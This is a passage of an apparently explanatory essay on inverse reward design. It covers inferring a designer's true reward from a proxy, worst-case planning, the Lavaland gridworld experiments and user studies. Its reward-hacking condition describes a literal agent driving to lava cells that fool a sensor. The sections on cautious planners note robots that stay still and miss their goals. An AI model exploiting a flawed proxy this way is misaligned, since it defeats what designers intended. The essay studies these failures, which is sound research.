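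The 2017 paper avoids this mismatch by using the noisy planner both to generate the imagined demonstrations and to interpret them. The demonstrations then include some lawn crossings, in the proportion that a person with a grass weight of −2 would produce. At β = 5, MaxEnt-Z gives −2 a probability of 0.950, compared with 0.963 for the exact method with the same planner. Implementations of MaxEnt-Z should use the same planner for both steps.

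The noisy planner produces the average feature counts from the proxy, so the weights that best reproduce those counts are always the proxy's own. Weights that training never tested stay free. As β grows, MaxEnt-Z therefore becomes a literal reading of the proxy on everything the training environment tested.

This matters if Alice exaggerates her dislike of grass to allow for Rob's noise, writing −5 when her true weight is −2. At β = 50, the exact method gives almost equal probability to −2 and −5, because a careful designer with either true weight would write −5. MaxEnt-Z puts 99.8% on −5. It cannot represent a person who wants one thing and writes another for the robot's benefit, because it assumes a demonstrator who acts on her own reward. The thirst penalties that helped Singh and colleagues' simulated animals would cause the same error. Sample-Z is the better choice for designers who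 tune a proxy to compensate for the robot's weaknesses. Otherwise, MaxEnt-Z with a moderate β should be adequate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both methods on their lava maps.

### Showing a route or writing a reward

Even if Alice could demonstrate routes herself, writing a reward could give Rob more evidence about what she wants. A demonstration shows him one route from one start, while a reward determines a route from every start. If Alice watches Rob set out from twenty different cells and is satisfied with all the results, she has endorsed twenty routes.

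The rejected alternatives also differ. A demonstrator who takes a path rejects every other route, including pointless ones, whereas a designer who writes a proxy reward rejects the behaviours that other proxies would have produced, each of which is optimal for some reward function.

Demonstrating also requires her to be able to do the task. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, which nobody can steer by operating its motors directly. In practice, people demonstrate by giving a series of points, and a controller moves the arm from one to the next. Hadfield-Menell observes that such a demonstration is a kind of proxy reward that changes over time. With an ordinary proxy, the planner finds the movements and the designer only has to judge them, but unlike a demonstrator, she has to put what she wants into numbers.

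The earlier map with a third route through lava illustrates that last difference. Alice's usual proxy, which gives lava a weight of 0, almost rules out a true weight of −10. If she walked the map instead, she would see the lava and go around it, even if she had never thought about what weight to give it. One such walk at β = 1 raises the probability of −10 from a third to 87%. Demonstrations can convey preferences that a person forgot to write down, provided she encounters what those preferences are about.

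Demonstrations on the map without lava give Rob no more information about the lava weight than the proxy did. Even a thousand real walks there would leave that weight at its prior.

### What no amount of behaviour can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain uncertain about the reward even with unlimited data. They asked which changes to a reward leave the observed behaviour unchanged, because no algorithm can use that behaviour to tell apart two rewards that both produce it.

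One such change is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number and adds to the reward for each move the new state's number minus the old one's. (With discounting, the new state's number is first multiplied by the discount rate.) For example, suppose Rob gets an extra reward of 1 for every step nearer the target and −1 for every step away. Every route to the target then gains the same total, equal to the distance from the start to the target, so neither Alice's demonstrations nor her choice of proxy could reveal whether she values progress for its own sake.

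Another change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, shifts reward among the possible outcomes of a move while keeping the average the same. Suppose a step north lands Rob on dirt or in a puddle with equal probability. Rewards of −1 for both outcomes average −1, and so do rewards of 0 for the dirt and −2 for the puddle. A person choosing whether to step north would behave the same way under either reward function.

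The remaining ambiguity also depends on how the person errs. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, Skalse and colleagues prove that behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. On Alice's map, perfect walks can therefore never distinguish a grass reward of −2 from one of −5. If she errs in the way Bayesian IRL assumes, unlimited data determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Her occasional lawn crossings would then show how much she dislikes grass, since they are much rarer at −5 than at −2. This result depends heavily on her errors following the exponential formula, and Skalse and colleagues stress that people are rarely perfectly optimal or fallible in exactly that way.

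Much of this ambiguity is harmless while Rob stays where he learned. If the same route is best under all the remaining rewards, he doesn't need to know which one is right. The ambiguity becomes harmful when he moves to a new environment. A theorem that formalizes the lava problem shows that when the training data are trajectories, the reward for anything unreachable in training can take any value. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm, which in a Bayesian method is the prior.

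They also prove that smaller differences can be enough. Suppose that at deployment a step north always lands in the puddle. The two rewards that were equivalent in training now give −1 and −2. A third reward, +99 for dirt and −101 for the puddle, also averaged −1 in training but now gives −101. Wherever the odds of where a move ends have changed, then for any value, some reward fits the training data perfectly and assigns the move that value. The proof needs rewards that can be set separately for each move and each place it can end. A linear reward with one weight per type of ground has less freedom, because Rob's other steps through puddles constrain the same weight. This is a practical reason to use a few meaningful features instead of a separate number for every move.

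Another kind of evidence helps when it is ambiguous in different ways from the evidence Rob already has. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. Rob would learn much less if Alice gave a second demonstration or proxy on the same lawn than if she gave one on a map with new terrain.

### Every signal as a choice

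Demonstrations and proxies are two cases of one formula in Jeon and colleagues' account of reward learning, which they call reward-rational choice. To interpret anything a person does, the modeller specifies the set C of options she chose from and a grounding function ψ, which gives the robot behaviour that each option stands for. The probability that she chooses option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ξ) | ξ ~ ψ(c)]) / Σ exp(β E[r(ξ) | ξ ~ ψ(c′)])

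The sum runs over the options c′ in C. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory and ψ maps each one to itself. For a proxy, C is R̃ and ψ is the robot model π, so the formula becomes the likelihood used in inverse reward design. When a person switches a robot off, her options are to do that or to let it continue, and ψ maps switching it off to the trajectory in which the robot stops and stays where it is.

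The formula also applies to instructions. Suppose Alice could tell Rob "go to the target", which either route satisfies, or "keep off the grass", which only the long route satisfies. Jeon and colleagues ground an instruction in all the trajectories consistent with it, each equally probable. If Alice says "keep off the grass", the formula gives the result in the last row below. All three rows use β = 1.

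| What Alice does | Her options | Posterior on grass 0, −2, −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes her proxy | Nine proxies | 0.099, 0.436, 0.465 |
| Walks the long route | Two routes | 0.060, 0.440, 0.500 |
| Says "keep off the grass" | Two instructions | 0.136, 0.369, 0.495 |

The instruction is the weakest evidence against a grass weight of 0. If she had said "go to the target", Rob would still have taken the path half the time, so choosing the wrong words would have mattered less to her.

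If the signals are independent given the true reward, the modeller can multiply their likelihoods. Combining a written proxy with a real walk this way leaves a 1.4% probability that Alice doesn't mind grass. Including both the proxy and MaxEnt-Z's imagined demonstrations would count the same evidence twice, because the demonstrations are derived from the proxy.

Before asking for feedback, a robot can also use the common formula to calculate which kind is expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two trajectories were best later, for fine-tuning. The researchers also point out that a person's choice among kinds of feedback is informative. If Alice switches Rob off when she could have corrected his course, the situation was presumably more urgent.

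### Newer Bayesian methods

Since MaxEnt-Z turns a proxy into demonstrations, a modeller could in principle apply any Bayesian IRL method to them. Most such methods take lists of states and actions, not average counts, so the modeller would run the noisy robot with the proxy in the training environment and give the method the recorded trajectories. The robot's noise should match the errors that the method assumes in its demonstrator, because perfect walks led MaxEnt-Z to wrong inferences at β = 5.

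One gain would be speed. A sampler that runs a chain over rewards has to plan again for every proposal to find the Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by making small changes to the reward and reusing the previous solution. ValueWalk, a newer sampler, works mainly on the Q-values and converts them into rewards, which is much easier than planning. For example, if a step has a Q-value of −6 and the best Q-value in the next cell is −5, the reward for the step is −6 − (−5) = −1.

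*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports using ValueWalk where each state had its own random reward, and the slower PolicyWalk in a more structured environment. Lava maps are also structured, because a few weights determine the reward in every cell. Arbitrary Q-values usually don't match any choice of those weights, so ValueWalk may not be faster on lava maps. Giving every cell its own reward would make it faster again, but then Rob would learn nothing about grass he hadn't seen.

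For rewards with many parameters, chains of either kind become slow. Variational inference is faster because it fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it, but it tends to be too certain. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found one variational method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for deciding what to ask next. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that an earlier method of this type understates the variance because it ties the posterior over rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values, and so to a single policy. The 2026 paper instead models the uncertainty in the optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it. If that works as intended, it suits inverse reward design well, because a cautious robot depends on the width of the posterior. For example, Rob would go straight into the lava if his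 posterior for its reward were too narrow around 0.

Being uncertain about a reward is different from the reward itself being random. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer random rewards, such as the payoff from gripping a fragile object. They compare the whole distribution of the expert's returns with the learner's, not just the averages. They note that earlier Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about a fixed reward. Alice's lava weight is fixed but unknown to Rob, so he needs the kind of uncertainty those earlier methods represent.

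The most useful addition may be the method in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) for choosing the state where the expert's next demonstration starts. For each possible start, the robot calculates how much it expects to learn from a demonstration there. The paper illustrates this with a grid that has a goal, an inescapable jail, and mud, water and lava whose rewards the robot doesn't know. A previous method looked for states where the expert's next action was hard to predict. It could keep requesting demonstrations from the jail forever, because all actions there are equally good, which makes the expert's choice unpredictable but also uninformative.

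Their main method aims for a policy whose regret, the reward the robot loses by not acting optimally, stays below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. With Alice's proxy, the robot could start from the posterior that inverse reward design gives it, in which the reward for grass is mostly known and the reward for lava is very uncertain, and ask for real demonstrations only where the uncertainty matters. It would then ask Alice for a walk that starts near the lava, where her choice of route would resolve that uncertainty. This works only if the lava is on the robot's map and Alice is available before the robot reaches it.

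## The lava gridworld experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both approximations, Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z, in Lavaland, a simulated version of Alice's problem. They gave Rob a proxy reward written for maps without lava, had him navigate maps with lava, and counted how often he ended up in it.

The posterior leaves the lava weight as uncertain as the prior did, so it cannot keep the agent out of the lava by itself. The experiments therefore test the inference together with cautious planning.

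### Building the maps

Lavaland is a grid on which Rob moves one cell north, south, east or west at each step. Every cell is dirt, grass, target or lava. Under the true reward, Rob should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava.

If each cell got its terrain separately at random, the map would be a speckle with no lawns or paths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assign a probability to each whole map. They describe the rule in words, which amount to something like this:

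log P(map) = a × (neighbouring pairs with the same terrain) − b × Σₖ (shareₖ − quotaₖ)² + constant

Here shareₖ is the fraction of the map that terrain k covers, quotaₖ is the fraction the experimenters want, and a and b are positive numbers that they don't report. The first term makes maps with patches of terrain more likely. The second keeps the amount of lava about the same across test maps. Anyone rebuilding Lavaland can draw such maps with the Metropolis procedure, starting from a random map and proposing a new terrain for one cell at a time.

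The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which keeps the same ratio of dirt to grass. Both sets of percentages add up to 100, so they presumably exclude the target cells.

The outcome measure is the share of runs in which Rob touches at least one lava cell. If each cell independently had a 5% chance of being lava, a ten-cell route chosen without regard to lava would hit it about 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A hit is less likely when the lava is in patches.

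The paper does not state the size of the grid, the number of steps in a run, the value of β, the number of sampled proxies, the number of rewards drawn from the posterior, or the number of runs used for each result, so anyone reproducing the experiments has to choose these settings.

### Two conditions with a lava indicator

In the two easier conditions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call proofs of concept, Rob's features are indicators that say which terrain a cell has.

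The side-effects condition is Alice's original problem. It has four indicators, for dirt, grass, target and lava, and the lava indicator is never on in training.

The reward-hacking condition is the two-sensor problem described earlier. Each sensor has an indicator for grass, dirt and target, for a total of six indicators. In the version that *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* describes, the proxy uses only the first sensor, which registers lava as the target.

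In both conditions, the experimenters drew the proxy uniformly at random. This is convenient, but it conflicts with the method's assumption that a designer picks proxies for the behaviour they produce. In the designer model, a uniform draw corresponds to β = 0, where a proxy carries no information about the true reward. Some of the proxies drawn may have rewarded Rob for walking on grass, and if he computed his posterior with a positive β, he would wrongly infer that Alice likes him to. Counting lava contacts cannot reveal that mistake, so these two conditions test whether Rob stays uncertain about what training left open, but not whether he learns the right thing about grass.

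### Two conditions without one

A designer who never thought of lava would not realistically give Rob a lava indicator, so in the two harder conditions he receives 50 numbers for each cell instead. Each cell's numbers are a random draw from a 50-dimensional Gaussian distribution, a bell curve whose average and spread depend on the terrain type. Lava has a distribution too, but no one has shown Rob an example.

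The experimenters chose a sensible proxy reward of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. They did not use random proxies because most random rewards on so many features are uninteresting, as they explained in the draft reviewed for NIPS 2017 (the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS). They gave the chosen reward to Rob in two ways.

In the raw-observations condition, the proxy's weights come from a linear regression that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 sampled examples of the three known terrains. Rob can then be unsure about lava without having a feature for it. Suppose, for example, that each cell gave only two readings. The first is 1 on dirt, −2 on grass and 10 on the target, and the second is 0 on all three. A weight of 0.1 on the first reading reproduces the three rewards exactly, whatever the weight on the second. If lava reads (1, 5),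 a proxy with a weight of 0 on the second reading values lava at 0.1, the same as dirt. A weight of −1 fits the examples equally well but values lava at −4.9. Inverse reward design treats both weights as possible, so Rob's estimate of lava's reward covers a wide range.

In the classifier condition, a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy gives those labels weights of 0.1, −0.2 and 1. All methods did much worse in this condition.

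The literal agent does badly because one mislabeled lava cell is enough to lead it into the lava. A 12-by-12 map with 5% lava has about seven lava cells. If the classifier independently mistook each of them for the target one time in ten, at least one would look like the target on 52% of maps, and Rob would see a reward of +1 in the middle of the lava.

The classifier proxy also makes the inference harder. Rob looks for a reward that is linear in the 50 raw numbers, because lava differs from the known terrains only there. If he used the classifier's labels instead, lava would be labelled dirt, grass or target, and he would have no reason to be uncertain about it. But the behaviour he has to explain came from a planner that used the labels, which are not a linear function of the raw numbers. The regression proxy is itself a linear reward, so at least one candidate fits the behaviour perfectly,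 but there may be no such candidate for the classifier proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the inference has to find a linear reward that matches the behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it, and that the first task is considerably easier when the proxy is linear.

The effect of these rewards depends on whether the run ends when Rob reaches the target. If it does, he gains by wandering, because dirt is worth +0.1. The formal setting has runs of fixed length, and if Rob can stay on the target and collect +1 at every step, he has a reason to hurry.

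### Choosing a route under uncertainty

In the running example, Rob arrives on a test map with two routes to the target, a 3-step route that crosses one cell of lava and a 5-step route entirely on dirt. Neither has any grass, so only the lava weight is in doubt, and its three values are equally probable.

| True lava weight | Route through lava | Dirt detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 7 | −5 |
| 0 | −3 | −5 |
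| −10 | −13 | −5 |
| Average | −3 | −5 |
| Worst | −13 | −5 |

The literal agent uses Alice's lava weight of 0, compares −3 with −5 and drives into the lava. A robot that maximises its expected reward under the posterior does the same. With linear rewards, this is equivalent to planning with the average weights, and the average lava weight is 0, so the robot's uncertainty about the weights doesn't affect its decision. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* still uses expected-reward planning and mentions cautious planning only as an alternative. That is reasonable when the designer has seen every feature in at least one training environment.

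Worst-case planning compares −13 with −5 and takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of rewards {wᵢ} from the posterior and choose the route whose lowest value under any of them is highest. They describe two ways to do this. The first takes the minimum over the whole trajectory:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

The second takes a separate minimum at each step:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₛ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(s)

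The sum runs over the states s in the trajectory, and φ(s) gives the features of state s. Both rules give −13 and −5 in the running example because only one cell is in doubt.

The trajectory rule and the step rule give different results when there are several unfamiliar terrains. Suppose Rob has sampled two rewards, one with −10 for lava and +10 for ice, the other with +10 for lava and −10 for ice. A route over one cell of each totals 0 under both rewards, so the trajectory rule doesn't penalize it. The step rule takes the worst value for each cell, −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, so it gives the route −20, which is lower than its total under either reward.

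The step rule is also much easier to compute. It gives each cell its own lowest reward, so an ordinary planner can solve the map. The trajectory rule has no fixed reward per cell, so an ordinary planner won't work. "Inverse Reward Design" cites a linear programming method for this case, from research on learning from demonstrations.

Drawing more rewards makes the planning more cautious. The lowest of 10 independent draws falls on average around the 9th percentile of the distribution, and the lowest of 100 around the 1st. The dissertation relates this to Value-at-Risk, a financial measure of how bad an outcome is at a chosen low percentile.

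### The need for a reference point

Worst-case planning has a flaw that planning for the average does not. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at it "totally failed" and that it took him a long time to find out why.

The problem comes from anything that has the same effect on every training route, such as the target, whose weight Alice's proxy does not determine. Suppose Rob draws reward A, with 0 for both the target and lava, and reward B, with 100 for the target and −10 for lava. The training route in the table is the 6-step path that Alice's proxy produces.

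| | Route through lava | Dirt detour | Training route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | −3 | −5 | −6 |
| Reward B | 87 | 95 | 94 |
| Worst of A and B | −3 | −5 | |
| A, minus training route | 3 | 1 | |
| B, minus training route | −7 | 1 | |
| Worst after subtracting | −7 | 1 | |

Reward B penalizes lava, but its large target weight raises the total for both routes so much that B never gives the minimum. The planner therefore uses only reward A and enters the lava. The target weight should not affect the choice, since both routes reach the target. In a real sampler these constants vary at random, and Hadfield-Menell explained that they often determined the minimum more than the actual trade-offs did.

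The problem goes away if the planner first subtracts from each reward the value that reward gives a common reference. The planner then maximises minᵢ [wᵢᵀφ(ξ) − cᵢ], where cᵢ is the reference's value under reward wᵢ. With the training route as the reference, the lava route scores −7 under reward B, and Rob takes the detour.

A change in how the modeller counts features can cause the same failure. If the lava feature is the number of lava cells minus one, the lava route scores 0 on it and the detour −1. Every training route shifts by the same amount, so the posterior doesn't change. But the lava route is now worth −3 under all three lava weights of the running example, while the detour is worth −15 if the weight is +10. The detour therefore has the lower worst case, so the cautious robot takes the lava route.

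Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points.

The simplest option is to set the features of Rob's initial state to zero, so that staying there is worth the same under every reward. When Rob is very unsure of the true reward, he stays there or tries to.

The training feature counts, φ̃, are the average counts for the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. Rob then defaults to that training behaviour, as far as the new map allows.

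The last candidate is cᵢ = log Z₁(wᵢ), the logarithm of the normalising constant from maximum entropy IRL. After subtraction, a route's score is the log probability that a noisy planner with reward wᵢ would take it, so the score depends on all the other routes on the map. In the running example, this reference wrongly favours the route through lava.

| Reference | Worst score, lava route | Worst score, detour | Rob takes |
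|---|---|---|---|
| None | −13 | −5 | Detour |
| Training feature counts | −7 | 1 | Detour |
| Log of the normalising constant | −8 | −12 | Lava |

If lava is worth +10, the detour falls 12 short of the best route, while driving in falls only 8 short if lava is worth −10. This reference makes Rob count missed opportunities as losses, and here the missed opportunity is the larger loss.

Before the main experiment, the experimenters tried all six combinations of rule and reference point on the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions. The choice of rule made the biggest difference, and taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over the whole trajectory. They suspect this is because the inference is approximate. The trajectory rule needs one sampled reward that is bad for every dangerous terrain at once, while the step rule needs only a bad sample for each.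 With three unfamiliar terrains and independent weights like those in the running example, ten draws include a single reward with −10 for all three terrains about 31% of the time, and at least one −10 for each terrain about 95% of the time.

The training feature counts did best among the reference points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the test and training maps, which usually leaves a route much like the training ones, and they expect the right choice of reference point to depend on the situation. A household robot in a flooded kitchen, for example, may find nothing that resembles its training, and standing still could be the better default. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell concluded more generally that if a robot should act differently when it doesn't know what to do, someone has to specify that behavior, because uncertainty alone doesn't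 determine it.

### Results

The main experiment compared a literal agent with two robots that used inverse reward design, one with Sample-Z and one with MaxEnt-Z. Both the paper and the dissertation present the results as bar charts without printed values, so the results can only be stated roughly. The dissertation's axis ends at 40% for the two conditions with a lava indicator and at 80% for the two without.

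| Condition | Literal agent | Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, lava indicator | Often drives through lava | Avoid it |
| Reward hacking, two sensors | Goes to cells that fool the first sensor | Do so less often |
| Raw observations | Much like the first two conditions | Much like the first two conditions |
| Classifier outputs | Clearly worse | Clearly worse |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that their approach substantially outperforms the literal agent and reliably avoids the failures when features are plain terrain indicators. They don't say whether Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z did better. One NIPS reviewer asked what the error bars represented, and the published text doesn't explain them. Another found the toy problems suitable as illustrations and the experiments correctly executed, but wanted to see the method tested on a real problem with a reward supplied by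 a person.

The comparison slightly favours the new method. The experimenters chose its planner based on lava contacts in two of the four conditions they then reported, whereas the literal agent had nothing to tune. I don't expect this to explain a large gap, but it makes small differences hard to interpret.

### What a lava count can and cannot measure

A robot that never moved would get a perfect score in every condition, because it would never touch lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show example routes on which their robot reaches the target, but they do not report how often it does, how long it takes, or how much true reward it collects. A rebuilt experiment should at least record the share of runs that end at the target and the true reward lost compared with a robot that knows w*.

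The reference point raises a similar doubt, because the training maps contain no lava and a robot that falls back on its training behaviour would tend to avoid lava even without the posterior. A robot that only imitated its training feature counts might have done well too, but the experiments didn't test one.

The same goes for the prior. In the side-effects condition, a robot that skipped the inference and planned for the worst case under the prior would avoid lava just as well.

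The inference lets a cautious Rob avoid lava without also avoiding grass. If Alice writes a grass weight of 0, the posterior at β = 5 gives a true grass weight of −2 a probability of about 1 in 44,000, and −5 even less, so Rob walks on grass. With only the prior, he avoids both. Lava contacts are equal in the two cases, so the published measure does not capture the most important difference between them.

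### More than novelty detection

A much simpler robot could record the terrain it saw in training and refuse to enter anything else. In the side-effects condition, it would do as well as inverse reward design, and with raw observations it could compare each cell with the 1,000 known examples. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their system detects and avoids unfamiliar situations. They did not test it against a plain novelty detector, so the experiments don't show whether it would do better than one.

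The two-sensor condition provides the best argument. Checking each sensor's reading against past readings would not flag a lava cell, because the first sensor reads it as a target and the second as grass, and Rob has seen both readings many times. Suppose Alice's proxy gives +10 for a target and −2 for grass on the first sensor, with a penalty of 1 per step. In training, putting the same weights on the second sensor, or half on each, would have given each route the same total as her proxy did. In the test, lava is 2 steps away and the real target is 5 steps away.

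| Where the true weights lie | Go to the lava | Go to the target |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor (the proxy) | 8 | 5 |
| Half on each | 2 | 5 |
| Second sensor | −4 | 5 |

The literal agent goes to the lava. The worst-case planner values the lava at −4 and the target at 5, so it goes to the target. The average planner also goes to the target, because the inference spreads the weight over both sensors, which lowers the lava's expected value to 2, against 5 for the target. It fails only if the real target is more than 8 steps away. Unlike in the side-effects case, the posterior helps here even without a pessimistic prior or a cautious planner.

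A detector that instead recorded combinations of readings would treat "target on one, grass on the other" as new. But with many features, almost every cell is a new combination, and most of these are harmless. Suppose training had shaded lawns and both shaded and sunny dirt, on maps that made clear how Alice values grass and sun. A sunny lawn is a new combination, but with a linear reward its value follows from what Rob already knows, so inverse reward design doesn't flag it.

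Conversely, if the training map contained lava behind a wall that no route could cross, a novelty detector would classify lava as familiar, but the posterior would still have no information about its weight, since no proxy could have sent Rob there. The posterior is informative about a feature only if the designer's choice of proxy depended on it, and having seen the feature in training is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

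### Avoiding the gold as well

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot avoiding whatever it is unsure about also misses good things, such as a giant pot of gold. On the running example's test map, the detour leaves Rob 8 better off if the unknown terrain is worth −10 to Alice, 2 worse off if it is worth 0, and 12 worse off if it is worth +10. These three values are equally probable, so the detour loses him 2 on average.

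Filan asked Hadfield-Menell why a robot should do anything but maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell agreed that, as far as the robot can tell, the red cells could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. He defended caution as a substitute for the prior with a heavy low tail, because it doesn't require the modeller to write down exact probabilities. He also suggested that conservative planning is probably better in expectation for a component that works with a simplified model of the world.

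In the example, Rob maximises expected reward by taking the detour once the average lava weight drops below −2, which happens when the probability of −10 exceeds that of +10 by more than 20 percentage points. With worst-case planning, the modeller doesn't have to estimate those probabilities, but Rob also avoids the lava when the odds are clearly good. If −10 had a probability of 1% and +10 had 99%, Rob would still take the detour if even one of his samples were −10, which happens about 63% of the time with 100 samples.

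If the robot finds something good that Alice, the designer, didn't foresee, such as a pot of gold, it can ask her about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) predicted that such follow-up questions would be key to using the posterior over true rewards well, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* gives a method for choosing them.

### A later version with batches of maps

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions to the designer with cautious planning. Its setup differs too much from Lavaland to count as a replication. The robot starts without a written proxy and, as in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, asks the designer which of a handful of reward functions works best on a given map. The maps are 12-by-12 grids with walls and goal cells, and they come in batches. The designer answers the same question separately for each map in a batch. The robot updates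 its beliefs after each answer and carries them over to the next batch.

Asking about several maps worked better than asking repeatedly about one. With a single map and the same way of choosing questions, the robot came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 questions, but never fully identified the true reward. With four batches of five maps, it identified the reward after 30 answers. With ten maps per batch, it needed only 10 answers, all to the same question. This agrees with the idea that a second map can resolve ambiguity left by the first.

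Liampas also ran a test similar to the lava problem, in which each new batch introduced features that had been zero on every earlier map. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance, slightly more than when all the features were present from the start. While the robot was still very unsure, the cautious planner's routes had about half the reward variance of routes from a planner that maximised average reward.

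His planners worked cell by cell, as the better rule in Lavaland did. Two of them used the worst reward among 10 or 100 samples. Two others took the average reward and subtracted the reward's variance, multiplied by 1 or by 100. A multiplier of 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty. But the multiplier is hard to interpret, because variance grows with the square of the reward scale. On the running example's test map, the lava weight has a variance of about 67, so any multiplier above 0.03 makes Rob go round the lava.

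Liampas measured how much true reward a robot loses compared with one that knows the reward function, which the Lavaland experiments did not measure. The cautious planners lost much more than the ordinary one until the robot had nearly identified the reward, after which both became optimal at about the same time. In his example routes, the cautious robots stay close to where they started, which he calls blindness to success. Those robots would have scored perfectly on a count of lava contacts. He also notes that a robot with a strong enough penalty on uncertainty might ignore its goal, or even prefer a harmful action whose reward it is sure of.

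The designer in these experiments was a program that knew the true reward and chose its answers at random, with better options more likely. Liampas points out that a person would find the task harder, because people don't know their true reward function and can't easily judge a reward by its weights.

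## Tests with human designers, and other ways to use a flawed reward

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan recruited people to write rewards, which the experiments on Lavaland and Liampas's maps had not done. They wanted to make reward design easier. Engineers usually adjust a single reward until it works on every test map, but a change that fixes one map often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they wrote a separate reward for each map and let the robot combine them.

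### Combining rewards that disagree

The second map described earlier, where crossing one cell of grass shortens the trip from 8 steps to 4, shows how the combination works. Suppose Alice's true grass weight is −2, so she wants Rob to take the path on the first map and cross the grass on the second. Working on one map at a time, she writes −5 for the first and 0 for the second. Each reward produces the route she wants on its own map, but read literally they contradict each other. Inverse reward design multiplies their likelihoods. At β = 1 this gives:

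| True grass weight | Likelihood, first map | Likelihood, second map | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.165 | 0.140 |
| −2 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.580 |
| −5 | 0.167 | 0.071 | 0.280 |

The most probable weight is −2, which Alice didn't write for either map. If she had wanted one reward for both maps, she would have had to find −2 herself, because it is the only one of the three weights that works on both.

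### The user studies

Thirty people took part in the first study, which used a gridworld with five kinds of terrain. They set the reward weights with sliders, once for each of five maps separately and once for all five together. Ratner and colleagues showed them the route that a hidden true reward produces and asked for weights that reproduce that route, so the right answer was known. The researchers recorded how long people took, how they rated the ease and speed of each process, and the robot's regret, which is the true reward it lost on 100 new maps.

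The second study had 60 participants and a simulated robot arm with seven joints that moved near a table, a vase and a person. The reward had four weights, one each for the hand's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

In both studies, writing separate rewards took significantly less time and led to significantly lower regret, and people found it easier. In the gridworld, the average ease rating rose from 2.35 with the joint method to 5.49 with separate rewards. Averaged over the two studies, people took 51.4% less time and the robot's regret was 69.8% lower. Everyone in the gridworld study wrote the separate rewards first, so practice would have favoured the joint method. The arm study balanced the order.

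Separate design changes both how people work and how the robot interprets the result. To distinguish these effects, Ratner and colleagues also ran the inference on the jointly written rewards. In the gridworld, this lowered regret compared with optimizing those rewards directly. The paper mentions this gain only briefly, but it is direct evidence that a robot can do better by inferring what a person wants from their reward than by optimizing it as written.

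Separate design still had significantly lower regret in both studies. Both versions now used the same likelihood, so the remaining gap must come from the rewards people wrote. Only the behaviour a reward produces enters the calculation, so a participant who reproduced the target route on every map would have produced the same posterior by either method. People who had to write one reward for all five maps must therefore have accepted the wrong route on some of them.

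Three follow-up studies, with 80 people each, varied the gridworld maps. One changed how many reward functions would reproduce the target route. When few did, the task was usually harder, but the robot's regret on new maps was lower. Equation (2) predicts the lower regret, because a behaviour that fewer proxies produce gives more evidence about the designer's objective. Another study changed how many of the five terrains each map contained. Separate design helped most with three or four, and made little difference with two or five. The last study used 3, 5, 7 or 9 maps. Separate design led to lower regret throughout, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five.

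### What the studies leave untested

These results support the idea that a reward is evidence about the behaviour a designer wants in a particular environment. They do not test the exponential formula, because no condition used a different model of people's errors. A simpler rule, such as keeping every reward that gives the right route on all the maps, might have worked just as well.

Participants were also shown the route they had to copy, whereas a real designer has to work out what she wants and can forget about lava. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Copying also differs slightly from the task in the model. If another route is worth just as much as the target, the two are equally good under the likelihood, but a participant trying to match the picture would see the other route as a mistake.

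The likelihood for jointly written rewards is also a simplification, because it multiplies one likelihood per map, as if the designer could have picked a different alternative on each. If Alice writes −2 for both of her maps, this gives the posterior in the table above. Comparing her reward with the other eight across both maps at once would give 0.101, 0.670 and 0.229, which puts more probability on the right answer. The joint method might therefore have come closer to separate design with a better likelihood.

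The robot planned with the average of the posterior, so the studies did not test whether cautious planning works with rewards that people wrote.

### Designers who make the same mistake every time

In the exponential formula, mistakes are random and a designer has no habits.

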